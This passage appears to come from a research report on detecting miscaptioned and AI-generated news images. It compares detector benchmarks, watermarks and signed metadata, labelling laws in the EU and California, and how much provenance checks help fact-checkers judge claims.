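| MiRAGe | Generated news pictures | 0.531 | 0.517 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General use | 0.539 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | General use | 0.640 | 0.631 |
| MIC | This benchmark | 0.949 | 0.903 |

MIC is the only detector trained on this benchmark, so it is the only one for which one half is less familiar than the other. SNIFFER, from 2024, did slightly worse than guessing. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its original task, in which the whole picture comes from another event. In MIC-Bench, the picture shows the right event and only a detail such as a flag or sign is wrong. SNIFFER may therefore have failed more because the errors are small than because a generator made them. It might also have missed similar edits made by hand with ordinary software.

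Training on the right kind of example can help a great deal, as MIC shows. Zeng and colleagues made MIC by training the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored only 0.589 beforehand. They first trained it on worked examples, then rewarded it for correct verdicts, for naming the type of inconsistency, and for descriptions and explanations that matched the reference answers.

But every inconsistent picture in MIC-Bench has been through GPT-Image-1.5, and every consistent picture is an untouched photograph, so a detector could do well by looking for traces of the generator. Zeng and colleagues report that MIC doesn't rely solely on whether a picture looks generated, but it may still do so in part. The examples are also unlike most misinformation, because the generated pictures contradict true captions. Someone who wants to deceive readers will usually generate a picture that supports a false caption.

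### From one generator to another

Zeng and colleagues also had a different generator, FLUX.2-klein-9B, make the same edits. MIC still beat the other detectors, but its performance dropped noticeably. The researchers suggest that training had partly adapted MIC to the look of GPT-Image-1.5's pictures. The edit instructions were the same, so a detector that judged only the pictures' content should have done almost as well, unless FLUX.2 carried out the edits less clearly.

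Whether caption detectors transfer between generators is an open question. "MisCaption This!" contains captions from only one model, LLaVA-1.6, and VERITE contains captions written by people, so neither can test this. A detector trained on LLaVA-1.6's captions might miss a newer model's captions if they are less rambling and better informed about the news. This is a real possibility because the results on caption length show that accuracy on one model's captions does not reliably predict accuracy on other captions.

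### From one dataset to another

Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, measured transfer between three large collections:

- **MMFakeBench** has 11,000 image-text pairs from mixed sources, including rumours written by models and images altered by AI.
- **MiRAGeNews** contrasts real news pictures and captions with invented captions and pictures generated to illustrate them. The study used 14,159 pairs.
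- **VLDBench** has 31,339 articles with pictures.

The researchers combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three fusion methods and three simple classifiers into 225 detectors for each collection. They tested each detector on its own collection, on the two others, and with either the picture or the text removed, for 3,375 experiments in all. The table gives the average macro-precision, the mean of the precision for true and for false items. Guessing gives about 50%.

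| Training collection | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 73.17% | 63.25% | 54.51% |
| MiRAGeNews | 62.56% | 88.33% | 49.25% |
| VLDBench | 52.64% | 52.03% | 62.84% |

In all six transfers, detectors scored between 8.33 and 36.30 points lower than detectors trained on the target collection. The gap was smallest from MMFakeBench to VLDBench, but this is weak evidence of transfer because even detectors trained on VLDBench did poorly there. Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews had an AUROC of 0.489 on VLDBench, so they were no better than chance at ranking false items above true ones.

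Transfer worked best between MMFakeBench and MiRAGeNews, possibly because both contain generated or AI-altered pictures. The tests with missing inputs support this explanation. Removing the pictures lowered the scores of MiRAGeNews detectors by an average of 21.68 points, while removing the text lowered them by only 6.48. Since the false items in MiRAGeNews have generated pictures and the true ones have real photographs, these detectors had probably learned mainly to recognise generated pictures. That would be of little use against false claims paired with real photographs.

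Better encoders hardly improved transfer. Detectors using SigLIP, the best image encoder, averaged 79.19% when tested on the same collection they were trained on but only 57.73% on a different one, almost the same as with CLIP. The researchers kept all the encoders fixed and trained only the final classifiers, so a detector trained end to end might transfer better. They also cut every text to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which must have removed most of a typical VLDBench article.

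These results don't isolate the difference between human-made and generated material, because the three collections also differ in subject, text length and the definition of false. They do show that a high score on one collection is weak evidence that a detector will work on another, even when both are supposed to measure the same thing.

### When the picture fits the caption perfectly

Consistency checking relies on the assumption that a false claim and its picture don't quite match. This is reasonable when people have to find an existing photograph, because the best one available may show the wrong street, season or uniform. With an image generator, they don't have to find one, because the generator makes the picture from the words.

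The table shows four possible posts about a flood in Hereford, with invented scores for how well each picture matches its caption. Suppose a detector flags any pair that scores below 0.24.

| Picture | Caption | Match score | Flagged? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of Sunday's flood | Mill Street flooded on Sunday | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| Photograph of a flood on another continent | Mill Street flooded on Sunday | 0.20 | Yes | No |
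| Photograph of Mill Street from an earlier flood | Mill Street flooded on Sunday | 0.27 | No | No |
| Generated picture of a flood that never happened | Mill Street flooded on Sunday | 0.33 | No | No |

The detector misses the old photograph of Mill Street because a photograph rarely shows its date, a weakness that existed long before image generators. It also misses the generated picture, which shows everything in the caption. That picture can even score higher than the genuine photograph, because news captions often mention people and events that the photograph doesn't show, whereas Stable Diffusion's guidance scale makes each picture follow its caption more closely. Raising the threshold to catch the generated picture would also flag the true post, and lowering it wouldn't help.

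More elaborate detectors have the same weakness. Shalabi and colleagues' detector would generate a second picture from the false caption and treat its resemblance to the first as a sign of a good match. LAMAR would probably predict a caption vector close to that of the false caption, because the picture shows exactly what the caption describes. *Fact or Fake?* mentions generated pictures that people repeatedly share as proof of troop movements in a particular city. A generated picture of tanks on a city street would match a caption reporting tanks there, even if there were none.

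Zeng and colleagues make the same point about MiRAGeNews. Its generated pictures illustrate invented captions, so the whole story is false, and any conflict between the picture and the real world is accidental. Fact-checkers can sometimes use such accidents. One used knowledge of Nigeria's driving rules to expose a generated photograph of Muslims praying on a road in Abuja. MIC is meant to automate this kind of reasoning, but in a sample of 30 of its errors, it missed the incorrect detail altogether in 15 and attributed something to the wrong country or brand in nine.

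Such errors will also become rarer as more generators search the web for what real places look like. Showing that the flood never happened would then require evidence from outside the post, such as the river level on Sunday or someone else's photograph of the same street.

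## How reliably can an image be identified as AI-generated?

A generated picture can match a false caption perfectly, so fact-checkers also need to find out whether a model made the picture. They can run a synthetic image detector, which estimates from the image alone whether a model generated or altered it, or use software to look for provenance signals, which are marks that a generator adds when it makes the file. A surviving mark is strong evidence, but many generated images don't have one. A detector gives an answer for any image, but in a recent test on pictures that had circulated online, most detectors missed more than half of the AI images.

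### Traces in the pixels

A camera's sensor leaves random noise in a photograph. A generator leaves other traces, such as faint regular patterns from the decoder that expands a compressed grid into a full-size image. People usually can't see them. A typical detector looks for them in three steps:

1. It shrinks the image or cuts out part of it, because its neural network works on a fixed size.
2. The network turns the pixels into a list of numbers. Developers usually start from a network that has learned from millions of ordinary pictures, then train it further on images labelled real or generated.
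3. A classifier turns the numbers into a score from 0 to 1. The detector calls the image AI-generated if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

Evidence that an image is AI-generated can be lost before a detector analyzes it. Effort, a detector from 2025, examines only a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. That is less than 2% of a 2,048 by 1,536 pixel photograph, so an edit near the edge has no effect on the score. Platforms compress images by discarding fine detail, which can remove the traces a generator leaves, and a screenshot resizes the picture, with much the same effect. A new generator may also leave traces that were absent from the detector's training data.

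Image detectors can learn shortcuts, as text classifiers do. If the real training photographs are compressed and the generated ones aren't, a detector can score well by recognising compression. B-Free, another 2025 detector, was trained on real and generated images with matched content and processing to try to prevent this.

General-purpose vision-language models can also judge whether a picture is real when prompted. They rely more on what the picture shows, such as misshapen letters or an event that never happened.

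### A test on pictures tied to public events

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested detectors on images that had circulated online, mostly as apparent evidence of public events. The researchers used language models to search news sites, fact-checks and social media for candidates. Human reviewers accepted a candidate only if there was specific evidence that AI had made or altered it, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The researchers did not use detectors to choose images, because that would have favoured fakes that detectors already catch. The collection, released in October 2026, has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

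The team tested 24 systems: ten visual detectors, six vision-language models adapted for image forensics and eight general-purpose models. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI images correctly identified and the share of real photographs correctly identified. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows a selection.

| System | Type | Average on eight other benchmarks | WildAIGC-Bench | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged |
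|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | Visual detector | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | Visual detector | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | Visual detector | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| PGC | Visual detector | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% |
| UniGenDet | Forensic vision-language model | 77.3% | 67.7% | 45.0% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | General-purpose model | Not tested | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
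| GPT-5.6 | General-purpose model | Not tested | 69.4% | 40.5% | 1.7% |

All ten visual detectors scored below their averages on the eight other benchmarks. The share of AI images they caught fell by 21 to 70 percentage points, while half of them became better at accepting real photographs. A lower threshold would catch more fakes but wouldn't solve the problem, because the detectors also became worse at ranking AI images above real ones. PE-518's AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.986 to 0.566. Yu and colleagues had trained this detector partly on data from one of the eight benchmarks, so its average on them is somewhat inflated.

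Detectors often miss the same images, which limits the benefit of consulting several. Of the 600 AI images, 222 (37%) were classified as real by at least three quarters of the 24 systems. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that every visual detector missed. But when the researchers paired each visual detector with each general-purpose model and counted an image as AI-generated if either flagged it, balanced accuracy was higher than for the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairs. In the rest, the extra false alarms cancelled out the gains.

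Small edits were especially hard to detect. The collection includes 20 edited images with their originals, and in 17 of these pairs most systems classified both versions as real. In one case, somebody used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront, then submitted it to prove that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems classified both versions of this picture correctly.

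General-purpose models relied partly on clues outside the picture to catch AI images. 126 of the AI images included surrounding material, such as the text of a post. When the researchers cropped this out, the models' detection rate on these images fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points, and GPT-5.6's fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. In one example, the crop removed a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator Sora, and the model then misidentified the image as news footage. A triage system can give a model the whole post, but this won't help if someone has reposted the picture without the surrounding material.

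Yu and colleagues defined AI images broadly enough to include real footage in which AI had sharpened blurred faces. Of the 24 systems, 23 classified one such picture as real, and some readers would agree with that label. The general-purpose models' training data may also have included some of the fakes, or articles debunking them. About 59% of the real photographs came from two news sites, so the low false-alarm rates may not apply to the blurry, much-copied pictures common on social media.

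### Performance falls as generators improve

Chrysidis and colleagues used CONVEX, their dataset of misleading posts on X, to measure how detection changes over time. They took all 10,866 images labelled AI-generated from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images, which should be real, from the same years. They tested three detectors and three vision-language models without further training. The table shows the four tools for which they give figures for both the start and end of the period.

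| Tool | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Real images wrongly flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free (detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 (vision-language model) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (vision-language model) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

The tools became less accurate mainly because they missed more of the newer fakes, while their false-alarm rates stayed fairly level. RINE correctly classified 74.2% of images in early 2023 and 54.0% in late 2025. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate over the whole period, at 69.9%. It caught 55.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 15.1% of the real ones.

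Better generators are the most likely explanation, but the images aren't a random sample from each period. If Community Notes contributors became better at spotting subtle fakes, the later images would be harder to identify for that reason too. The researchers' hand checks also found errors in the labels. Gemma 3 helped assign those labels using the notes, so it may have made some of the same mistakes in labelling and detection, which would inflate its score.

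B-Free wrongly flagged 27.8% of the real images in CONVEX but only 3.1% of those in WildAIGC-Bench. Labelling errors could explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from the images, since those in CONVEX had been through social media and most of those in WildAIGC-Bench came straight from news sites. A false-alarm rate measured on one source of photographs therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another.

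### Fake documents and screenshots

Most detectors were trained on pictures of people, objects and scenes. A generated notice or receipt is mainly text on a plain background, where the traces of AI generation may look quite different. In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 to make 600 fake images of news pages, official notices, app screens, certificates, charts and exam papers, and gathered 450 real images of the same kinds. Some of the fakes looked like clean screenshots and others like scans, faxes or photographs of a screen.

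The researchers reported how many fakes each system caught while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the real images. If a system exceeded that limit at its normal setting, they raised its threshold until it met the limit.

| System | Fakes caught, normal setting | Real images wrongly flagged, normal setting | Fakes caught within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | 75.2% |
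| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 69.5% |
| Sightengine (commercial detector) | 54.6% | 5.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| AI-vs-Real (open detector) | 78.7% | 69.1% | 2.5% |

AI-vs-Real caught the most fakes in the table at its normal setting, but it also wrongly flagged more than two thirds of the real images. With false alarms limited to 5% of real images, the three open detectors each caught less than 4% of the fakes, and the 15 vision-language models averaged 10.5%. Hive did much better, but the test covers only one generator, and Hive may have been trained on that generator's images. The test also understates how well Hive can do at a 5% false-alarm rate, because the researchers left it at its normal setting, which is stricter.

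Twenty university students also judged a sample of 100 fake and 100 real images, with five students judging each image. Their majority verdicts identified 63.0% of the fakes but mislabeled 27.0% of the real images as fake, far more than Hive or Opus did.

When vision-language models missed a fake, their explanations often cited its tidy layout or its resemblance to a normal app screen as signs that it was real. These explanations may not show how the models reached their answers, but the models did catch a smaller share of fakes that looked like photographs of a screen (18.1%) than of clean ones (34.4%). They may have treated flaws in the photograph-like images as effects of glare and blur rather than as signs of a fake.

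### What happens with the newest generators?

In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (August 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested four recent detectors on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. For each generator, they compared 726 fakes with 726 real images, including natural scenes, documents and pages that mix text and pictures. They made some fakes from written prompts, some from descriptions of real images and some by editing real images.

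The four detectors were 91% to 98% accurate on two older benchmarks, but only 57% to 83% accurate on the GPT Image 2 set and 72% to 81% on the Nano Banana 2 set. The type of image mattered too. PGC wrongly flagged 80.6% of the real natural scenes, compared with 14.6% of the real photographs in WildAIGC-Bench.

New generators may account for only part of this drop. Zhang and colleagues shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels, then compressed and slightly blurred it to imitate online sharing. This processing would weaken the traces left by any generator, and it may also have led PGC to misclassify real photographs as AI-generated.

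Zhang and colleagues then trained a new detector on half of their images and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was between 88% and 96%, depending on the generator and type of image. Training on fresh examples can evidently restore much of the lost performance. But the test images came from the same two generators as the training images, so the result provides little evidence of how well the detector would work on images from the next generator.

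### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a media file. Software that creates or edits an image records what it did and signs the record with a secret key. Another program can then check who signed it and whether anyone has changed the file since. The record can be detailed, but it is easy to lose. Wu and colleagues explain that re-encoding by a platform, file conversion, or a screenshot can strip it from an image.

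An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive some kinds of copying that remove metadata. Google's SynthID changes pixel values slightly, in ways that people can't see but a compatible detector can recognise. OpenAI now adds both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks to its images and offers a service for checking them.

| What happens to the image | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Pixel detector |
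|---|---|---|---|
| A platform compresses it | Often lost | May survive | Traces may weaken |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | May survive | Traces may weaken |
| It comes from a model that adds no marks | Never present | Never present | May still work |
| It comes from a new generator | Present if the company adds it | Present if the company adds it | May fail until retrained |
| Someone deliberately attacks the mark | Easy to remove | Possible to remove | Metadata removal has no effect |

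A surviving watermark can identify an AI-generated image when a reverse image search can't. On 17 September 2026, an X user posted pictures of Melania Trump and Caitlyn Jenner side by side to compare their looks. *Fact Check* (2026), from the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, traced the picture of Trump to a Reuters photograph taken in January 2025. A reverse image search for the picture of Jenner found only social media posts, and no original in any news report or archive. This didn't show whether the picture was fake or its original was just hard to find. An invisible watermark showed that OpenAI's tools had made the image.

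WildAIGC-Bench includes an aerial picture that appeared to show a Jamaican hospital wrecked by a hurricane. Of the 24 systems, 16 classified it as real, but Full Fact reported that the image had a SynthID watermark, and its layout differed from that of the actual hospital.

A missing watermark doesn't show whether an image is AI-generated. The image may be a real photograph, may come from a company that uses a different mark, or may have lost its mark. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can generate images without any marks. Determined users can also remove watermarks. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a method that security researchers presented in August 2026, which does this by altering an image's compressed representation.

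A watermark shows that a particular company's AI processed an image, but not that the whole scene is invented. Some photo editors use the same technology as image generators, so a watermark can appear on a real photograph that someone has only sharpened.

### Which labelling duties are in force?

The European Union and California both require many AI companies to mark what their systems produce. In the EU, the duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which covers synthetic images, audio, video and text. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty starts on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that day, and on 2 December 2026 for older ones. Both dates have passed, so the duty now applies to both groups. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever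 is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The marks must be machine-readable, so they may be invisible to readers. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that people and organisations that use AI systems have had a separate duty to disclose deepfakes since 2 August. A voluntary code of practice describes ways to comply with both duties.

Officials were still drafting common technical standards for the marks when the December deadline passed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The report also describes an exemption for tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the original. A fact-checker may therefore have to try several companies' checking tools, and some lightly edited photographs will legally have no mark.

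California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these services must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires each company's tool to recognise content from that company's own system, so an image that gets a negative result from one tool could still have come from another company's system.

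From January 2027, large online platforms must let users inspect provenance information, and from 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices also have duties, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office. The platform rule could especially help fact-checkers, who now often receive images after a platform has stripped the metadata. None of these laws adds marks to images made before the rules applied.

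### How should a triage team test a detector?

A team can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figure, because it depends on the generators, real photographs and threshold used in the vendor's test. The team needs to test the detector on its own collection of recent images. All the AI images should be newer than the detector's training data, and the labels should be based on evidence such as an original photograph or a watermark, never on another detector's output. The real images should come from the same sources as the team's daily work and include screenshots and compressed copies.

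The number of false leads the staff can handle should determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose a team receives 2,000 pictures a day, of which 100 are AI-generated, and has time for about 40 false leads. It can then wrongly flag about 2% of the 1,900 real pictures. The table compares GPT-5-mini's rates from the CONVEX test with those of a hypothetical detector set to that limit.

| Detector | AI images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
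|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini: catches 55%, wrongly flags 15.1% | 55 | 286 | 16% |
| Stricter detector: catches 40%, wrongly flags 2% | 40 | 38 | 51% |

The stricter detector misses 15 more AI-generated images but gives the staff about 250 fewer false leads. In the CONVEX test, where half of the images were AI-generated, 79% of GPT-5-mini's flags were correct. With the same error rates, only 16% would be correct if one image in 20 were AI-generated.

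The team would run the detector on 1,000 recent real images and choose a threshold that only 20 of them exceed. It would then test that threshold on a second set of real and AI images. Yang and colleagues chose their thresholds and measured false alarms on the same 450 real images, which tends to make the results look slightly better than they would be on new images.

Small tests also leave much uncertainty about rare errors. Hive's 0.9% false-alarm rate corresponds to four of those 450 images, so the true rate for similar images could plausibly be between about 0.25% and 2.3%. At those rates, the team with 1,900 real pictures a day would get roughly 5 to 43 false leads daily.

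A detector that works well on pictures of floods may be useless on evacuation notices, and an overall score can hide this. The team should therefore record results separately for generated scenes, small edits, documents and screenshots.

The team should repeat the test every few months and whenever a popular new generator appears, running the detector on both the old collection and a new one. If the detector does worse only on the new images, it probably needs retraining for newer generators. If its results on the old images have changed too, the vendor has probably altered the detector, and the team should set the threshold again.

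## Does knowing that an image is AI-generated help to judge the claim?

Knowing that an image is AI-generated helps a lot when a post offers the image as proof that something happened. It helps very little in a general stream of posts, because many generated images accompany true claims or no serious claim, and most false claims come with real pictures.

### Four combinations of image and claim

A post with a picture can claim that something happened and also that the picture shows it happening. A fact-checker who shows that the picture is generated has disproved only the claim about the picture. If "claim" means what the post reports about the world, there are four combinations:

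- **Real image, true claim.** A photograph showed a mother and child in Gaza during the humanitarian crisis. The chatbot Grok wrongly placed it in Yemen in 2016, and many X users repeated the error, but the German broadcaster DW confirmed that the picture was recent and came from Gaza.
- **Real image, false claim.** In October 2023, people shared old footage from Syria and Turkey as if it showed the war between Israel and Hamas, as Poynter (2023) reported.
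- **Generated image, true claim.** In January 2026, a generated picture showed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in US custody. The United States really was holding him, but verified pictures showed him in different clothes.
- **Generated image, false claim.** Another picture showed Iranian soldiers leading American airmen away from a stealth bomber that Iran had supposedly shot down. One of the soldiers had three hands.

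Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 Full Fact articles about content that AI had produced or might have produced in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, the source of the Maduro and bomber examples. They judged that 94 of the 112 items gave people a substantially false understanding and that the other 18 were wrong only in ways that hardly mattered. These proportions don't apply to generated images in general, because Full Fact seldom publishes an article when an investigation finds nothing false.

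Many generated images make no factual claim. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) introduced a dataset of AI-generated images from social media, labeled with those three categories. One of its examples of misinformation is a picture of an "ancient stone in Antarctica", which a user posted as evidence of something mysterious. The same picture would not deceive anyone if it appeared in a gallery of fantasy landscapes.

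When a generated image illustrates a true event, a verdict on the image can easily mislead readers about the event. In July 2025, Egyptians threw bottles of food into the sea, hoping currents would carry them to Gaza, and generated pictures of the scene spread online. PolitiFact (2025) rated the pictures "False" because they didn't show the event. The rating was correct, but someone who saw only that might conclude that nobody had thrown bottles. Grok's answers to users contained the opposite error, that the pictures were not AI-generated because the event was real.

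*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that visible "AI-generated" labels encourage people to confuse synthetic content with false content. Researchers sometimes build the same confusion into their tests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that generated images can contain true information, but their benchmark of fake documents treats every generated image as untrustworthy evidence. That rule makes sense for a receipt or a certificate, whose value depends on who issued it, but not for a poster about flood safety.

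### A queue of 10,000 posts

To see how much a detector could help to find false claims, suppose a triage system receives 10,000 posts with images, of which 500 make false claims.

| | False claim | No false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 80 | 950 | 1,030 |
| Real image | 420 | 8,550 | 8,970 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A detector that never made a mistake about whether an image was AI-generated would flag 1,030 posts, 80 of which make false claims. Its precision for finding false claims would be 7.8% and its recall 16%. If the staff picked 1,030 posts at random, they would find about 52 false claims. With the detector, they would find only 28 more and would still have to read all 1,030 posts.

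Now suppose the detector catches 70% of generated images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones, which is better than many detectors do on images from social media. It would flag about 1,170 posts, of which 77 make false claims, so its precision would be 6.6%. Of those 77 posts, 56 have generated images and 21 have real images that the detector misclassified, so more than a quarter of the false claims it flags would be flagged because of an error. A perfect detector would raise precision by little more than one percentage point, because the main problem is that whether an image is generated is only weakly related to whether the claim is true.

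The strength of that link depends on how common generated images are among posts with and without false claims:

odds of a false claim after a flag = odds before × (share of false claims with generated images / share of other posts with generated images)

Before the perfect detector flags a post, the odds that the post's claim is false are 500 to 9,500, or 0.053. Generated images appear with 16% of false claims and 10% of other posts, so a flag raises the odds to 0.084, or a probability of 7.8%. The next table keeps the 80 false claims with generated images but varies how many of the other posts have them.

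| Other posts with generated images | Posts a perfect detector flags | Flagged posts with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 175 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,030 | 7.8% |
| 16% | 1,600 | 5.0% |
| 25% | 2,455 | 3.3% |

At 16%, a flag doesn't help to judge the claim, because 5% of flagged posts contain false claims, the same as for all posts. At 25%, a flagged post is less likely than average to contain a false claim. Nobody knows the true share for a whole platform, and it probably varies greatly between, for example, a group for sharing jokes and a page for local news. If people use image generators more for ordinary purposes, the flag will become less useful even if detectors improve.

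### Do detectors help a system that searches for evidence?

*Fact or Fake?* compared three ways of judging posts: image detectors alone, a system that looks for evidence, and a hybrid that also receives a detector's result. The evidence-seeking system works in two stages:

1. **Search.** A vision-language model chooses among tools such as web search and image analysis, and explores several lines of enquiry about the text and the picture. Each line gets a score from 0 to 1 for the quality and variety of the search, and another for how strongly the evidence supports an answer. The search ends early when the product of the two scores is high enough, so one strong but isolated result should not be sufficient.
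2. **Debate.** One model argues as a sceptic and another as a supporter, both using the evidence from the search. A further model reads the debate and gives the verdict.

In the hybrid, the detector's verdict of "real" or "fake" and its confidence serve as evidence. The searching model has this evidence from the start, and the debaters can cite it later.

The researchers used two benchmarks. MMFakeBench mixes false text, misleading pictures, and pictures paired with text that doesn't match them. DGM4 consists of news pictures and captions in which other researchers altered faces or words, for example by swapping one person's face for another's. The table gives the F1 scores.

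| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRAMNet (detector) | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| BNext-M (detector) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| NPR (detector) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| FatFormer (detector) | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| ProDet (detector) | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Evidence-seeking system with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Evidence-seeking system alone | 0.81 | 0.55 |

The evidence-seeking system did best on both benchmarks. Adding a detector's output lowered its scores by 0.07 and 0.04 according to the paper's tables, though the summary gives a range of 0.04 to 0.08. The poor scores for detectors alone are consistent with earlier work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested three other image detectors on MMFakeBench and found F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.33.

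*Fact or Fake?* attributes the loss mainly to false reassurance. Most false items in MMFakeBench have misleading text or a mismatched picture, so a detector often labels the image "real" when the claim is false. The hybrid then gives too little weight to other evidence. The hybrid also wrongly rejected more true items.

One DGM4 example shows how this can happen. Someone had used the face-swapping program InfoSwap on a news picture, and the detector labeled the result real with high confidence. The system stopped examining the picture early, both debaters cited the detector, and the judge accepted the post. The detector was wrong about provenance, and a correct answer would have helped. The experiment therefore combines two problems, unreliable detectors and the weak link between provenance and veracity, without measuring how much each contributes.

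### How far does the result generalise?

The five detectors date from 2020 to 2024, and BNext-M relies heavily on facial features, which don't help with a picture of a flood. The paper doesn't identify which detector's results were given to the hybrid, although the choice could matter a lot. On DGM4, FatFormer scores about the same as it would by giving every picture the same answer, so a system can hardly benefit from using such results as evidence.

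Some of the detectors' figures on MMFakeBench also can't be right as they stand. The paper gives FatFormer an accuracy of 0.79 and an average recall of 0.53 across true and false items. In MMFakeBench, 70% of the items are false. The highest accuracy compatible with that recall would come from catching every false item and accepting 6% of the true ones:

0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.72

The researchers may have scored the detectors on a different sample or against different labels. This makes the gap between the detectors and the evidence-seeking system uncertain, but it doesn't directly affect the comparison between that system and the hybrid.

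Better-calibrated output would probably reduce the damage. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A less confident "real" verdict on the face-swapped picture might have led the system to keep looking. But calibration on one set of pictures may not hold for another, and even a correct "real" verdict is weak evidence about a claim. In the queue of 10,000 posts, the imperfect detector leaves about 8,830 posts unflagged, and 4.8% of them make false claims, compared with 5% of all posts. A system should therefore almost ignore a "real" verdict. A simple remedy would be to pass on only "AI-generated" verdicts, but *Fact or Fake?* didn't test this.

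*MERIT* (Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result on the same benchmark. Its system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to judge whether the picture looks generated or altered and whether it fits the headline, then searches the web for evidence about the headline. Removing the check for generated or altered pictures lowered F1 from 81.65% to 76.47% and the share of misleading pictures detected from 92% to 56%.

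Part of the explanation is that MERIT's check covers more than provenance. It prompts the model to look for impossible scenes and out-of-place objects as well as warped hands. This suits MMFakeBench, where one generated picture shows the Queen's face in the Thames above a true caption about boats. A model that detects the face has found a problem with the content, even if it hasn't recognised that the image is AI-generated.

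The benchmark also makes provenance look more useful than it is. MERIT classifies a post as misinformation whenever it is more than 60% confident that the picture is AI-generated. Liu and colleagues took all 3,300 true pairs in MMFakeBench from collections of real pictures, so the rule flags a true pair there only if the model mistakes a real picture for a generated one. In the queue of 10,000 posts, even with perfect detection of AI-generated pictures, the rule would wrongly flag 950 posts and correctly flag 80.

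### When the picture is the proof

The case for checking provenance is much stronger when a post relies on its picture. On 2 December 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) showed that a supposed photograph of an American airport security officer was made with OpenAI's tools. If a post like this offers no other evidence, its claim is unsupported once fact-checkers show that the picture is AI-generated. They can do so without interviewing the officer's colleagues or identifying the airport the picture is meant to show.

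Sometimes other evidence is also easy to find. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) is about a picture of the Israeli prime minister. An online tool traced the picture to OpenAI, and Lead Stories found no matching reports from established news outlets. The lack of reports is good evidence because journalists would probably have covered a genuine picture like this.

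Finding that an image is AI-generated does not settle whether the event it depicts happened, as a case from France shows. During unrest in Paris on 17 October 2026, a journalist on the television channel BFMTV said that, according to a police message, attackers had robbed a couple aged 80 and left them almost naked. The next day, an X account posted a picture that supposedly showed police helping the couple. By 19 October, one post had passed 3 million views, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026).

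Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) appeared that same day. Google's SynthID checker found an invisible watermark in the picture, and OpenAI's tool confirmed that the picture came from OpenAI. This proved that the picture was not a photograph of the couple, but it did not prove that the attack never happened. Paris prosecutors said they had no information to support the story, and Lead Stories called the incident unconfirmed.

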